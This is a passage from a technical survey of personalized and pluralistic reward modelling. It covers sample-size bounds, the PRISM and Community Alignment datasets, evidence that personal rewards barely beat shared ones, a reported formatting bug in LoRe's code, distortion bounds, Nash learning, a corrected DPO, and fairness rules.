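Suppose the developer has 1,000 questions, each about one pair of responses, and accepts a 5 percent chance of choosing wrongly on any of them. On every question, the amounts of lasting disagreement and hidden ties are at least 0.1 away from the thresholds at which the right choice would change. The number of repeat pairs per question, each consisting of two answers from one person, is then

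(32 / 0.1²) × ln(6 × 1,000 / 0.05) = 3,200 × 11.695 ≈ 37,400

Each question also needs about 149,700 ordinary anonymous answers and 2,340 answers from people who could abstain. For all 1,000 questions, the repeats alone come to about 37 million pairs.

The small margin is the main reason for needing so many repeat pairs. Doubling the margin to 0.2 cuts the number to about 9,400 per question, while reducing the number of questions from 1,000 to one cuts it only to about 15,300.

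These numbers are sufficient but usually higher than necessary, because the proof uses inequalities that hold for any population and are usually far from tight. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, the full rule chose reliably with at most 64 repeat pairs per question, alongside 512 anonymous answers, although the margins were somewhat larger. A standard calculation gives a figure between the two. If the developer already knows the overall split on one question, about 400 repeat pairs are enough to estimate its lasting disagreement to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence.

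A developer who only wants to know whether personalization is worth trying needs much less data. If the questions are chosen at random, about 800 pairs of answers where two different people answer the same question, and 800 where one person answers it twice, are enough to estimate the average lasting disagreement to within 0.1. This doesn't show which questions divide people, but it is a reasonable first step before paying for a larger study.

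### Sharing data across questions

The bound is so high partly because it treats every question separately, so an answer about the preferred length of a travel guide provides no information about the preferred length of a recipe. Personal rewards and mixtures assume that the same tastes affect many questions, so they are meant to need far fewer answers to each question. In LoRe's test on PRISM, people judged different conversations and made only about four comparisons each.

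Ge and colleagues show how this assumption can reduce the data needed when rewards are weighted sums of known features. With one comparison per person, the number of people needed to estimate the population's average taste grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the square of the allowed error. Reducing 4,096 features to five would cut the required number of people by a factor of about 800, while halving the allowed error would quadruple it. The number doesn't depend on how many questions the developer later wants to answer.

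With two comparisons per person, the number of people needed to estimate the spread of tastes grows only slightly faster with the number of features, so a second comparison can show how much people differ without much more data. Asking whether a preference is strong could in principle reveal the same thing from a single answer, whatever the threshold for "strong," but Ge and colleagues have no bound on how many people that would take. At certain thresholds, the method cannot recover finer details of how tastes are distributed, and near those thresholds small errors in the data could cause large errors in the estimate.

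These reductions in data depend on the model having the right features. If a preference for short recipes is unrelated to a preference for short travel guides, a model with one feature for length will be wrong about both, and data from more people won't correct it. Saravanan and colleagues' method doesn't assume that such preferences are related, which is why it needs so many answers.

### The price of rating each dimension

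Named value dimensions need most of their data from annotators, because users can set their own weights directly but the developer has to pay for ratings on every dimension. HelpSteer's annotators rated about 37,000 responses on five dimensions, or about 185,000 ratings in total. Rating both responses in a pair on all five dimensions takes ten judgments, while choosing the better response takes one. Adding a sixth dimension to the whole dataset would take about 37,000 more ratings, but adding a learned function takes no new kind of label.

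Some dimensions also need more raters than others. If HelpSteer2's initial agreement figures, 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence, give the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves, then averaging three people's helpfulness ratings gives a reliability of 0.72. Coherence would need 13 raters to reach the same level. The coherence figure may understate how well raters agree, because agreement tends to look low when nearly all responses are equally coherent. But in that case, the developer is paying for ratings that rarely distinguish one response from another.

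Collecting ratings on overlapping dimensions also wastes money. Eldagla and colleagues measured the overlap among eleven concepts and found an effective rank of about 3.5, so a developer who paid for ratings on all eleven might learn little more than from four well-chosen ones. A small pilot study could reveal such overlap before the developer pays for the full dataset.

However, the cost of ratings doesn't grow with the number of users. If a million users each answered 15 comparisons, they would make 15 million judgments, about 80 times as many as HelpSteer's annotators made. The developer wouldn't pay for those judgments, but users would have to spend time on them, and many might prefer to move a slider instead.

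## Whether personal rewards predict real people better

Asking users for comparisons is worthwhile only if a personal reward predicts their later choices better than a shared reward does. A fair test needs real people, choices the model hasn't trained on, and a shared reward fitted to the same data. It also helps to predict each person's choices with a reward fitted to somebody else. If that reward is equally accurate, the personal reward hasn't captured anything specific to the person it was fitted to.

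### Two datasets that record who made each choice

Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Each person first answered a survey about their background and values. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the person to rate. Any two answers with different ratings can serve as a comparison.

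In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build the Community Alignment dataset. At each turn, the annotator picked the best of four responses, which gives three comparisons between the chosen response and the others. Annotators also explained 44 percent of these choices in writing.

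| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Sets judged by the median person | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Who wrote the opening prompts | Participants | Researchers and annotators |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

The datasets also differ in where the responses come from. In PRISM, several models write the opening answers independently, and language models tend to express similar values. Zhang and colleagues measured this with 21 models, which only partly overlap with PRISM's. When a model wrote four separate responses to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time, on average. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort, but they can't show that preference by choosing among four secular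 responses.

To see how much this matters, the researchers had a language model relabel PRISM's responses as if it always preferred one value, such as tradition. Models trained on those labels hardly moved toward that value and beat the original model only about half the time. When one model wrote all the responses to a prompt together and was told to represent diverse values, the trained models won 70 to 90 percent of the time. Community Alignment uses this method, so it should capture differences that are missing from PRISM.

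### What people disagree about

PRISM's survey helps explain why a shared reward can work well even for people with different values. Participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Most people rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89. Matching the user's own values averaged only 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. So people mostly agree on several qualities that make an answer good, and a shared reward can learn those. However, the ratings were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for their choices, so a developer couldn't simply use the ratings as user weights.

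Some apparent differences in taste come from differences in topic. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and a model can be better at one topic than another. But disagreement remained when Kirk and colleagues compared people who had asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?"

Nationality explains only part of the disagreement. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose among responses selected to express different values. Choices varied widely within each country.

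Style also affected ratings in PRISM. Refusals and phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them, while longer answers and closing questions raised them. But these and other formatting features explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings. The rest includes the effects of the answers' content, personal taste and noise, which may be substantial given the inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

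### Why simulated users are easier to personalize for

Many successes of personal rewards come from tests on simulated users, whose preferences are much tidier than real people's. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each of 84 simulated users two preferences, such as for concise answers and for formal ones. GPT-4o wrote responses with contrasting traits, then chose between them after reading an instruction that named the user's two preferences. The responses therefore differed mainly in the same ways as the users' preferences, and the users had no other stated preferences.

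The same researchers also had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, based on their survey answers. They instructed it to focus only on which response was better for that user, not on which was better in general. Real participants received no such instruction, which discourages choices based on qualities that matter to nearly everyone, such as accuracy or clarity.

Eldagla and colleagues used a simulated population to show how large the effect can be. Its sixty users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and each user liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. The researchers left out pairs where a user had almost no preference. In one test, a single shared reward predicted 52 percent of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91 percent.

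### Splitting each reward into a shared and a personal part

To find out how much personal rewards add for real people, Eldagla and colleagues developed reward basis decomposition. Like LoRe, it gives each person a weighted sum of shared functions, but it allows negative weights and splits each person's weights into two parts:

w_i = w̄ + δ_i

The shared part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δ_i, is how far person i departs from it. Setting every δ_i to zero leaves a shared reward from the same data and fit, so the change in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

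In the earlier example, Maya's weights on detail and warmth are 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom's are 0.2 and 0.8. The shared part is 0.5 for each, and the personal parts are 0.3 and −0.3 for Maya and the reverse for Tom. Without the personal parts, the model predicts that both will choose response A, which is more detailed. Maya chooses it 88 percent of the time and Tom only 27 percent, so removing the personal parts lowers average accuracy from 81 to 57 percent.

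With real people, the personal parts of the rewards made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers took 200 Community Alignment annotators who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English, with a median of 225. They fitted the rewards to the internal representation of Skywork, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out conversation turns. Skywork alone predicted 64.0 percent of choices, and reward basis decomposition predicted 67.0 percent. Removing the personal parts lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points between runs, so the 3-point improvement came from the shared part.

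The personal parts added nothing measurable however strongly the fitting procedure penalized large ones, even with no penalty, so too heavy a penalty probably does not explain the result. They also did not help for the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. On PRISM, where each person supplied far less data, a participant's own reward predicted their choices no better than that of another participant chosen at random.

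The researchers also tried the case for which few-shot personalization is designed. They learned the shared functions from 140 annotators, then fitted only a personal part for each of 60 new ones:

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part only | With a personal part | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
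| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

The figures after the ± signs show the spread across only three runs. The drop with five comparisons is no larger than this spread, so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm. But adaptation didn't help at any of the four sizes. The shared part alone beat Skywork by 2.9 points on people whose choices it had never seen.

The researchers also divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The reward from one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 percent for that other half's own reward. Changing the dataset made a much bigger difference. The shared reward fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, less than the 63.6 percent that Skywork predicted in the same test. A shared reward may therefore need refitting for new prompts and responses, even when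 the annotators stay the same.

### How large a preference could the method miss?

A method that finds no personal preferences might be bad at finding them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on simulated users whose preferences they had set. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 points more accurate than another user's.

They also planted preferences in PRISM. They picked a direction in Skywork's representation and divided the participants into two groups. They shifted one group's chosen responses in that direction relative to the rejected ones, and did the opposite for the other group. With 15 comparisons per person, the method's accuracy rose from 54 percent without the planted preference to 83 percent with it. In the same test, people's own rewards predicted 88 percent of choices, while a shared reward predicted 57 percent.

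So PRISM contains enough data per person to reveal a strong preference, but the planted one was extremely strong. The weaker of the two reported shifts was half the size of a typical difference between two responses. Skywork's representation has 4,096 dimensions, so the part of that difference along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its total size. By this measure, the planted preference was about 32 times as large as the ordinary variation in that direction. Real preferences could be much weaker and still matter to people.

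The average could also hide larger gains for a few people with unusual tastes. If personal rewards raised accuracy by 4 points for 5 percent of annotators and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.2 points, about the same as the spread between runs.

Accuracy also misses some improvements, because it changes only when the predicted winner changes. The shared weights predict a 62 percent chance that Maya will choose response A, and her own weights predict 88 percent. If she chooses A, both predictions count as correct, although the personal one is better. Scoring the predicted probabilities would show the difference.

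The study used only one underlying reward model, Skywork, kept it frozen and allowed only weighted sums of its features. Skywork was trained to score responses for people in general, so it may have discarded some information about how their preferences differ, as Barreto and colleagues' simulations suggested. The 200 annotators made their comparisons in English, so the main test leaves out two thirds of Community Alignment, including most of the data that might distinguish speakers of Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian.

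### An error in LoRe's code

LoRe did worse than no personalization in this study. It predicted about 61 percent of held-out choices in Community Alignment, 3 percentage points fewer than Skywork, the unpersonalized baseline. LoRe had largely memorized its training data, predicting 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on.

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results, and Eldagla and colleagues traced the difference to an error in the released LoRe code. The code stores the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so rejected responses reach the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model can then identify the rejected response by its punctuation in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, roughly the same as the base reward model's.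 They report that Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected the published figures.

The code contained a second mistake. LoRe can keep its shared functions close to the original reward model, but the code used an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network instead of that model's scoring layer.

These errors undermine LoRe's published accuracy but not the idea of a weighted sum. On simulated users, the corrected LoRe predicted 89 percent of choices with two shared functions and 51 percent with one. The lower result is expected because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights.

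### Other methods on real people

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* points the same way for a wider range of methods. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, trained several personal methods and two shared rewards on PRISM, all starting from the same small language model. They then tested them on people who hadn't taken part in training:

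| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared reward, read from the last token | 64.5% |
| PReF | 62.7% |
| PAL | 62.5% |
| LoRe, updating functions and weights in turn | 60.3% |
| VPL | 60.3% |
| Shared reward, averaged over all tokens | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 56.5% |
| Separate small network for each user | 49.7% |

Every personal method did worse than the better of the two shared rewards. The two shared rewards differ by more than 5 points, so whether a personal method appears to succeed can depend on which one a researcher compares it with. PReF and PAL, for example, did better than the weaker one.

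Personal methods did much better on a dataset of summaries in which users had one of two simple style preferences. PAL predicted 87.0 percent of choices and LoRe 82.6 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the better shared reward. These methods can learn individual preferences when they are simple and strong. Rezk and colleagues attribute the more favorable results in earlier papers partly to missing shared-reward baselines and to released code that didn't reproduce the published figures.

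The best direct evidence that people like personalized responses comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who recruited 28 volunteers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons, between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized one. The researchers produced the personalized response by having GPT-4o revise the ordinary one in many styles and picking the revision with the highest personal reward. Volunteers preferred the personalized response 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 57 to 77 percent. Some preferred it almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent.

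This is an advantage over GPT-4o's usual answers, but it may not come from using each volunteer's own weights. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, and may have had similar tastes. If most of them liked concise and confident answers, a revision chosen with the group's average weights could have won just as often. Revising an answer could also improve it for everyone. The experiment didn't include responses based on average weights or on another volunteer's weights, so it can't separate these explanations.

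### Whether better ranking produces better responses

Even an accurate personal reward helps users only if it improves the responses they get. Rezk and colleagues tested this on scientific papers, where the author's own title shows what that person actually wrote. A language model read an abstract and wrote a title, and the researchers measured how many words it shared with the real one. They used shared or personal rewards to guide the model as it wrote. Here are some results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

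| Method | Ranking accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, updating functions and weights in turn | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Eight of the author's earlier examples in the prompt | None | 48.9 |

LoRe and the shared reward differed by 19 points in ranking accuracy but produced equally good titles. The other version of LoRe ranked titles as well as the shared reward but wrote worse ones on average, although its results varied widely between runs. Across all methods, those with higher ranking accuracy tended to have slightly lower overlap.

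One reason may be that a model can often pass the ranking test without having learned anything about the author's style. The rejected title belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so the model can choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract. Another possible reason is that guided writing requires scoring unfinished titles, while most reward models learn from complete responses. But a model designed to score unfinished text did no better, so this can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the best of several finished responses, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, avoids scoring unfinished text but takes longer.

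Adding earlier examples to the prompt worked best with the two larger models, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt included eight examples from the same author, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract. The result suggests that a person's past writing contains useful information that personal rewards don't capture. However, titles by any researcher in the same field might also help, so the gain may not come from the author's personal style.

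The same study shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate text it guided. The shared reward scored the guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9 percent of the time, although the guided titles' overlap with the real titles was only half a point higher.

### Predicting choices when the criteria are known

A reward model might fail because it can't tell what a person wants, or because it can't recognize a response that provides it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has about five criteria for what that user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them, and a reward model has to pick the first.

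Accuracy was nearly perfect when models had the user's true criteria, so the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants. Without any information about the user, the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9 percent, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage because it had written the responses. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of reward models. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level reached without any user information. This supports methods such as P-GenRM that express preferences in words.

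The test is less informative about learning from comparisons because it has only one question per user. Ma and colleagues therefore had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same person. PAL did no better than chance, and VPL predicted between 58 and 67 percent of the preferences.

A model also wrote the responses by following or breaking a list, and hired annotators, not the users who had asked the questions, checked them. The annotators also rated the chosen responses higher on general quality. For questions about society and culture, for example, helpfulness averaged 4.97 out of 5 for the chosen responses and 4.30 for the rejected ones. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right without any information about the user.

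Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark, unlike earlier ones, predicts which reward models will lead to better responses. It did better than two earlier tests, but its rank correlation with response quality was only 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. With only six reward models in the comparison, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. So their results don't overturn the conclusion that developers should test the responses themselves.

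### Telling absent differences from missed ones

The failure to find personal rewards in PRISM and Community Alignment has two possible explanations. People's lasting differences may be too small to improve predictions for ordinary prompts, or current models may be missing them. The most useful new data would come from asking the same people the same questions again. Community Alignment already shows how often different people disagree, because at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. If some of them judged the same prompts again, researchers could use Saravanan and colleagues' method to estimate how much of that disagreement lasts. The estimate would show whether there is little for a personal reward to learn or current models are missing lasting differences.

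Repeated choices would also show how much room for improvement remains. In the small retest described earlier, people made the same choice 68 percent of the time. Even a perfect model of each person would therefore predict only 68 to 80 percent of their choices, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. The shared reward predicts about 67 percent of choices in Community Alignment. If its annotators are similarly inconsistent, personal rewards could improve on that by at most about 1 to 13 percentage points.

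Researchers could then look for the missing differences in the data they already have by training the whole reward model on choices labeled by person, instead of freezing it, and by including the comparisons in other languages. They could also add artificial preferences to real data and weaken them until the method no longer detected them. This would show how strong real personal preferences could be and still go undetected.

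The clearest test with real users would be a larger version of the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. Each volunteer would compare three responses, based on their own weights, the group's average weights and a stranger's weights. All three would go through the same revision and selection, so if volunteers consistently preferred the first, their own weights would have to be the reason.

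## Whether population-level aims can be recovered

When a single policy has to serve everybody, the developer must decide whether it should aim for a high average, protect the worst-off, or give each group a share of the answers. The developer also needs data that show which response serves that aim, and comparisons often don't provide this information.

Suppose 75 percent of people gain 1 from response A over response B, and the other 25 percent lose 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group picks A 73.1 percent of the time and the smaller group 0.2 percent, so A wins 54.9 percent of comparisons. But the average change is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 6 = −0.75, so people are worse off with A on average. Now suppose instead that everyone gains about 0.20 from A. A again wins 54.9 percent of comparisons. The developer should choose B for the first population and A for the second, but the win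 rate is the same.

As in the summary example, the problem arises because the logistic curve flattens. A loss six times as large as a gain moves a person's choice probability only 2.2 times as far from 50 percent. If the curve were a straight line, the win rate would depend only on the average difference in reward, and the developer could calculate that average from the win rate. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other shape, the win rate doesn't determine the average, even when there are only two responses. A straight line can't describe every choice, since probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons if it has to work for every population.

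### When one comparison per person is enough

Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, one anonymous comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. This does not contradict the previous result, because their model relies on the strong assumptions described earlier: rewards are weighted sums of known features, the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction, and everyone's tastes are equally strong overall. The last assumption means that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1.

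The developer asks each person to compare two responses whose features differ in a randomly chosen direction. If the person prefers the first response, the developer records the difference in features, and otherwise records zero. Averaged over all directions, a person's records equal their weights multiplied by a constant, because everything at right angles to the weights cancels. The constant is the same for everyone because all the weights have the same length. Averaging the records over the population therefore gives the average weights, up to that constant, and applying the average weights to a response gives its average welfare.

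This works because comparisons that also vary other features show how much people care about each one. Suppose response A has one unit more detail than response B and the same warmth. Three quarters of people put a weight of 0.17 on detail and 0.99 on warmth, and the rest put −1 on detail and 0 on warmth. Most people prefer A, but its advantage averaged over everyone is about −0.12, which can't be learned from their choices between A and B alone. If A were also half a unit less warm, the majority would reject it, which would show that detail matters little to them compared with warmth.

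The opening example breaks the equal-length assumption if A and B differ in only one feature, because one group then cares six times as much about it as the other. A method that assumed equal lengths would count every gain or loss as 1, calculate an average of +0.5 and choose A. Giving everyone the same total strength of preference may be a fair way to count people, but it is the developer's decision, and the comparisons can't confirm it.

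The main proof also assumes that people always pick the response with the higher reward. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A person's noisy answers are still symmetric around their weights, so the same cancellation works, but the weights must still have equal lengths. Noise also weakens the signal. With five features and responses that differ by a length of 1, their bound requires about 15 times as many people as for error-free choices.

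If rewards are linear and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the developer can avoid the equal-length assumption by comparing options that differ very little, because the logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero. If the developer shrinks the difference between A and B to a tenth, 75 percent of people gain 0.1 from A and 25 percent lose 0.6. A then wins only 48.2 percent of the time, which correctly puts B ahead. It takes about 3,000 votes to distinguish this from an even split. However, people who can barely see a difference may choose carelessly, and the Bradley–Terry model may describe their choices badly.

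### How much average welfare a rule can lose

A developer who can't find the best response may still be able to limit the loss. Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare a method achieves. They assume all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s × (r(y) − r(y′))), where s measures how sharply choices follow rewards. Someone whose rewards for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the better one 73 percent of the time at s = 1 and 99.3 percent at s = 5.

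Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose there are 100 responses, s = 10, and a minority of 4.8 percent give one special response a reward of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and each of the others 0.01. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50–50. The special response has an average reward of 0.048, five times as high as any other, but a rule that uses only one comparison per person can find it only by luck.

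In general, no such rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 when s is large. The formula compares the influence of weak and strong preferences. At s = 10, a reward difference of 0.01 moves a choice probability 2.5 percentage points from even, and a difference of 1 moves it 50 points. A hundred times the reward difference has only 20 times the effect, so the mild preference has five times as much influence per unit of reward. More comparisons per person don't lower the bound for rules that rarely choose a response that loses to every rival.

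An ordinary single reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, and Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion without a drift penalty is at most D(s)² and, for large s, at least about s. This left a wide gap between linear and quadratic growth. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of it by proving an upper bound of 2D(s) for people who rank all the options:

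| Sharpness s | Best possible guarantee | Borda, 2025 upper bound | Borda, 2026 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The older bound is still better when s is below about 3.8. For sharper choices, Borda's worst case is roughly twice the best possible guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for ranking responses by how many other responses they beat, and show that this rule's worst case also grows in proportion to s. Training on the majority's choice for each pair therefore doesn't give a much better guarantee.

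These are worst cases, and typical losses can be much smaller. In the summary example, rewards run from 0 to 4, which corresponds to s = 4. Choosing medium summaries gives an average welfare of 1 when 4/3 was possible. That ratio of 1.33 is well below 2.07, the best guarantee for that sharpness.

### Nash learning and the drift penalty

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce a response, and the policy whose response a random person prefers wins. The goal is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, usually found by having the model play against versions of itself. If one response beats every rival, the policy always produces that response. If three responses beat each other in a cycle with equal margins, it produces each a third of the time.

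The guarantee holds because a policy that no opponent can beat wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that maximizes average welfare. A mild preference has at most D(s) times as much influence per unit of reward as a strong one, so the welfare-maximizing policy can have at most D(s) times the unbeaten policy's average welfare. Nash learning can still choose wrongly. In the opening example, it chooses A, which wins 54.9 percent of comparisons but lowers average welfare.

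The advantage of Nash learning grows when the developer limits how far the policy may drift from the starting model. Suppose there are three responses and s = 5:

| | Share of people | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C is clearly best on average. But suppose the starting model almost never writes C, and the drift limit prevents it from learning to. The policy can then choose only between A, with an average reward of 0.19, and B, with 0.03. If C makes up 99 percent of the responses that the developer sampled for comparison, the ranking of A and B depends almost entirely on how often each beats C. A beats C 3.2 percent of the time and B beats it 3.6 percent, so ordinary RLHF favors B. Nash learning compares the responses that the policy can write, and it favors A because A beats B 71 percent of the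 time.

Gölz and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that a drift limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with s. The distortion can be unlimited at a fixed s if the developer chooses which responses to pair instead of drawing each one independently. In both cases, Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(s), measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model. The guarantee also holds when a penalty replaces the strict limit. However, the exponential example depends on comparisons full of responses that the starting model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the starting model.

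### Correcting DPO with paired answers

A developer who records which answers came from the same person can do better than win rates allow. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO, which treats the win rate as if it were the logistic function of the average reward difference. They add a term for disagreement:

P(y beats y′) ≈ σ(Δ) + (α / 2) × σ″(Δ) × V

Here Δ is the reward difference averaged over people, V is the variance of that difference between people, and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. In theory α should be 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO. Like DPO, the method computes Δ from the policy's probabilities, so it needs no reward model.

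Anonymous data isn't enough to estimate V. Shirali and colleagues estimate it by training a second model to predict whether one person would give two particular answers. In the earlier example, a random person prefers the medium summary to the short one with a probability of 50.3 percent. If a random person made this comparison twice, independently, they would prefer medium both times with a probability of 35.7 percent. Subtracting 0.503² from 0.357 gives 0.104, the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives a variance of rewards. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the second model can learn from pairs of different questions.

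In a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people, ordinary DPO favored a compromise with low average welfare. The corrected version favored the right responses at α = 1 and came closer to the best policy as α increased. Shirali and colleagues didn't test this correction on a language model.

The correction is an approximation and can fail. In the summary example, it estimates a variance of about 1.7 when the true value is 3.6, because flattening hides some of the disagreement. At α = 1, the corrected fit still ranks medium summaries first, by a slightly larger margin than before, but at α = 3 it correctly ranks them last. A developer who doesn't know the true rewards would have trouble choosing α.

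The developer can calculate the average reward difference exactly if every type of person can be asked about every pair. The method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Suppose one person from each of three types compares medium and short summaries. All three prefer medium 2.5 percent of the time, and all three prefer short 6.9 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these figures is −1, which equals the sum of the three reward differences (1, −3 and 1). The average difference is therefore −1/3, so short is better.

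This method discards the other 91 percent of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training objective that fits the policy directly and finds the best policy must also discard every disagreement. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with simulated preferences about length. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for policies and from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models. But they drew new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the figures don't reflect the effect of losing the discarded data.

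The waste of data comes from skipping the reward model. A developer who can learn each type's reward can average the rewards, use the average to relabel the comparisons, and run ordinary DPO. This uses all the data and finds the best policy if the learned rewards are correct. Mixtures and personal rewards can therefore help optimize the average reward even when the developer trains only one policy.

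### Fairness depends on where zero is

Average welfare ignores how rewards are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a reward of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but most ideas of fairness favor the first.

Comparisons can't support that judgment by themselves. They reveal only differences in reward, so the developer can add any constant to all of one group's rewards without changing a single predicted choice. Here is the same example before and after adding 2 to the second group's rewards:

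| | Equal response, before | Unequal response, before | First response, after | Second response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of people | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Second half of people | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest reward | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A max-min rule picks the first response before the change and the second one after it, although nobody's choices are different.

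Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages avoid this problem. They consider rules that score a response from the rewards each type gives it. If adding constants to the types' rewards must never change the ranking, the difference between two responses' scores can depend only on the differences between their rewards. Under mild conditions, such as continuity, the score must then be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant. This excludes max-min and most other common measures of fairness. Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting each person equally, because unequal weights need a strong justification.

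The theorem concerns the zero point and doesn't determine the scale. Suppose one person picks her preferred response 73 percent of the time and another picks his 95 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives them reward differences of 1 and 3. He may care three times as much, or he may read more carefully. If careful reading explained the strong preferences of the 25 percent in the opening example, and their real loss were 2 instead of 6, the average change would be +0.25 and A would be the better choice. Average welfare therefore also requires comparable rewards, though they need only a common scale, not a common zero.

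### Replies from the defenders of fairness

A defender of max-min can choose the zero point deliberately. For example, the developer could measure each type's reward relative to the average that type gets from the starting model, so the rule would maximize the smallest improvement. This gives a definite answer, but it ignores how well the starting model already serves each type, which is hard to reconcile with protecting the worst-off.

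Developers can also protect a disadvantaged group with a weighted average, as Shirali and colleagues acknowledge. In the milder version of their offensive-response example, where the minority gives B a reward of −2, B has the higher unweighted average. If each member of the minority counts twice, B's average falls to 0.45, below A's 0.5. The developer needs other information to decide who is disadvantaged and how much extra weight to give them.

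Minimizing the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues propose, avoids the zero problem because any constant cancels. The rule falls outside the theorem because a response's score depends on what else is available. This has its own cost. Consider two types and three responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 0 | 2 | −10 |

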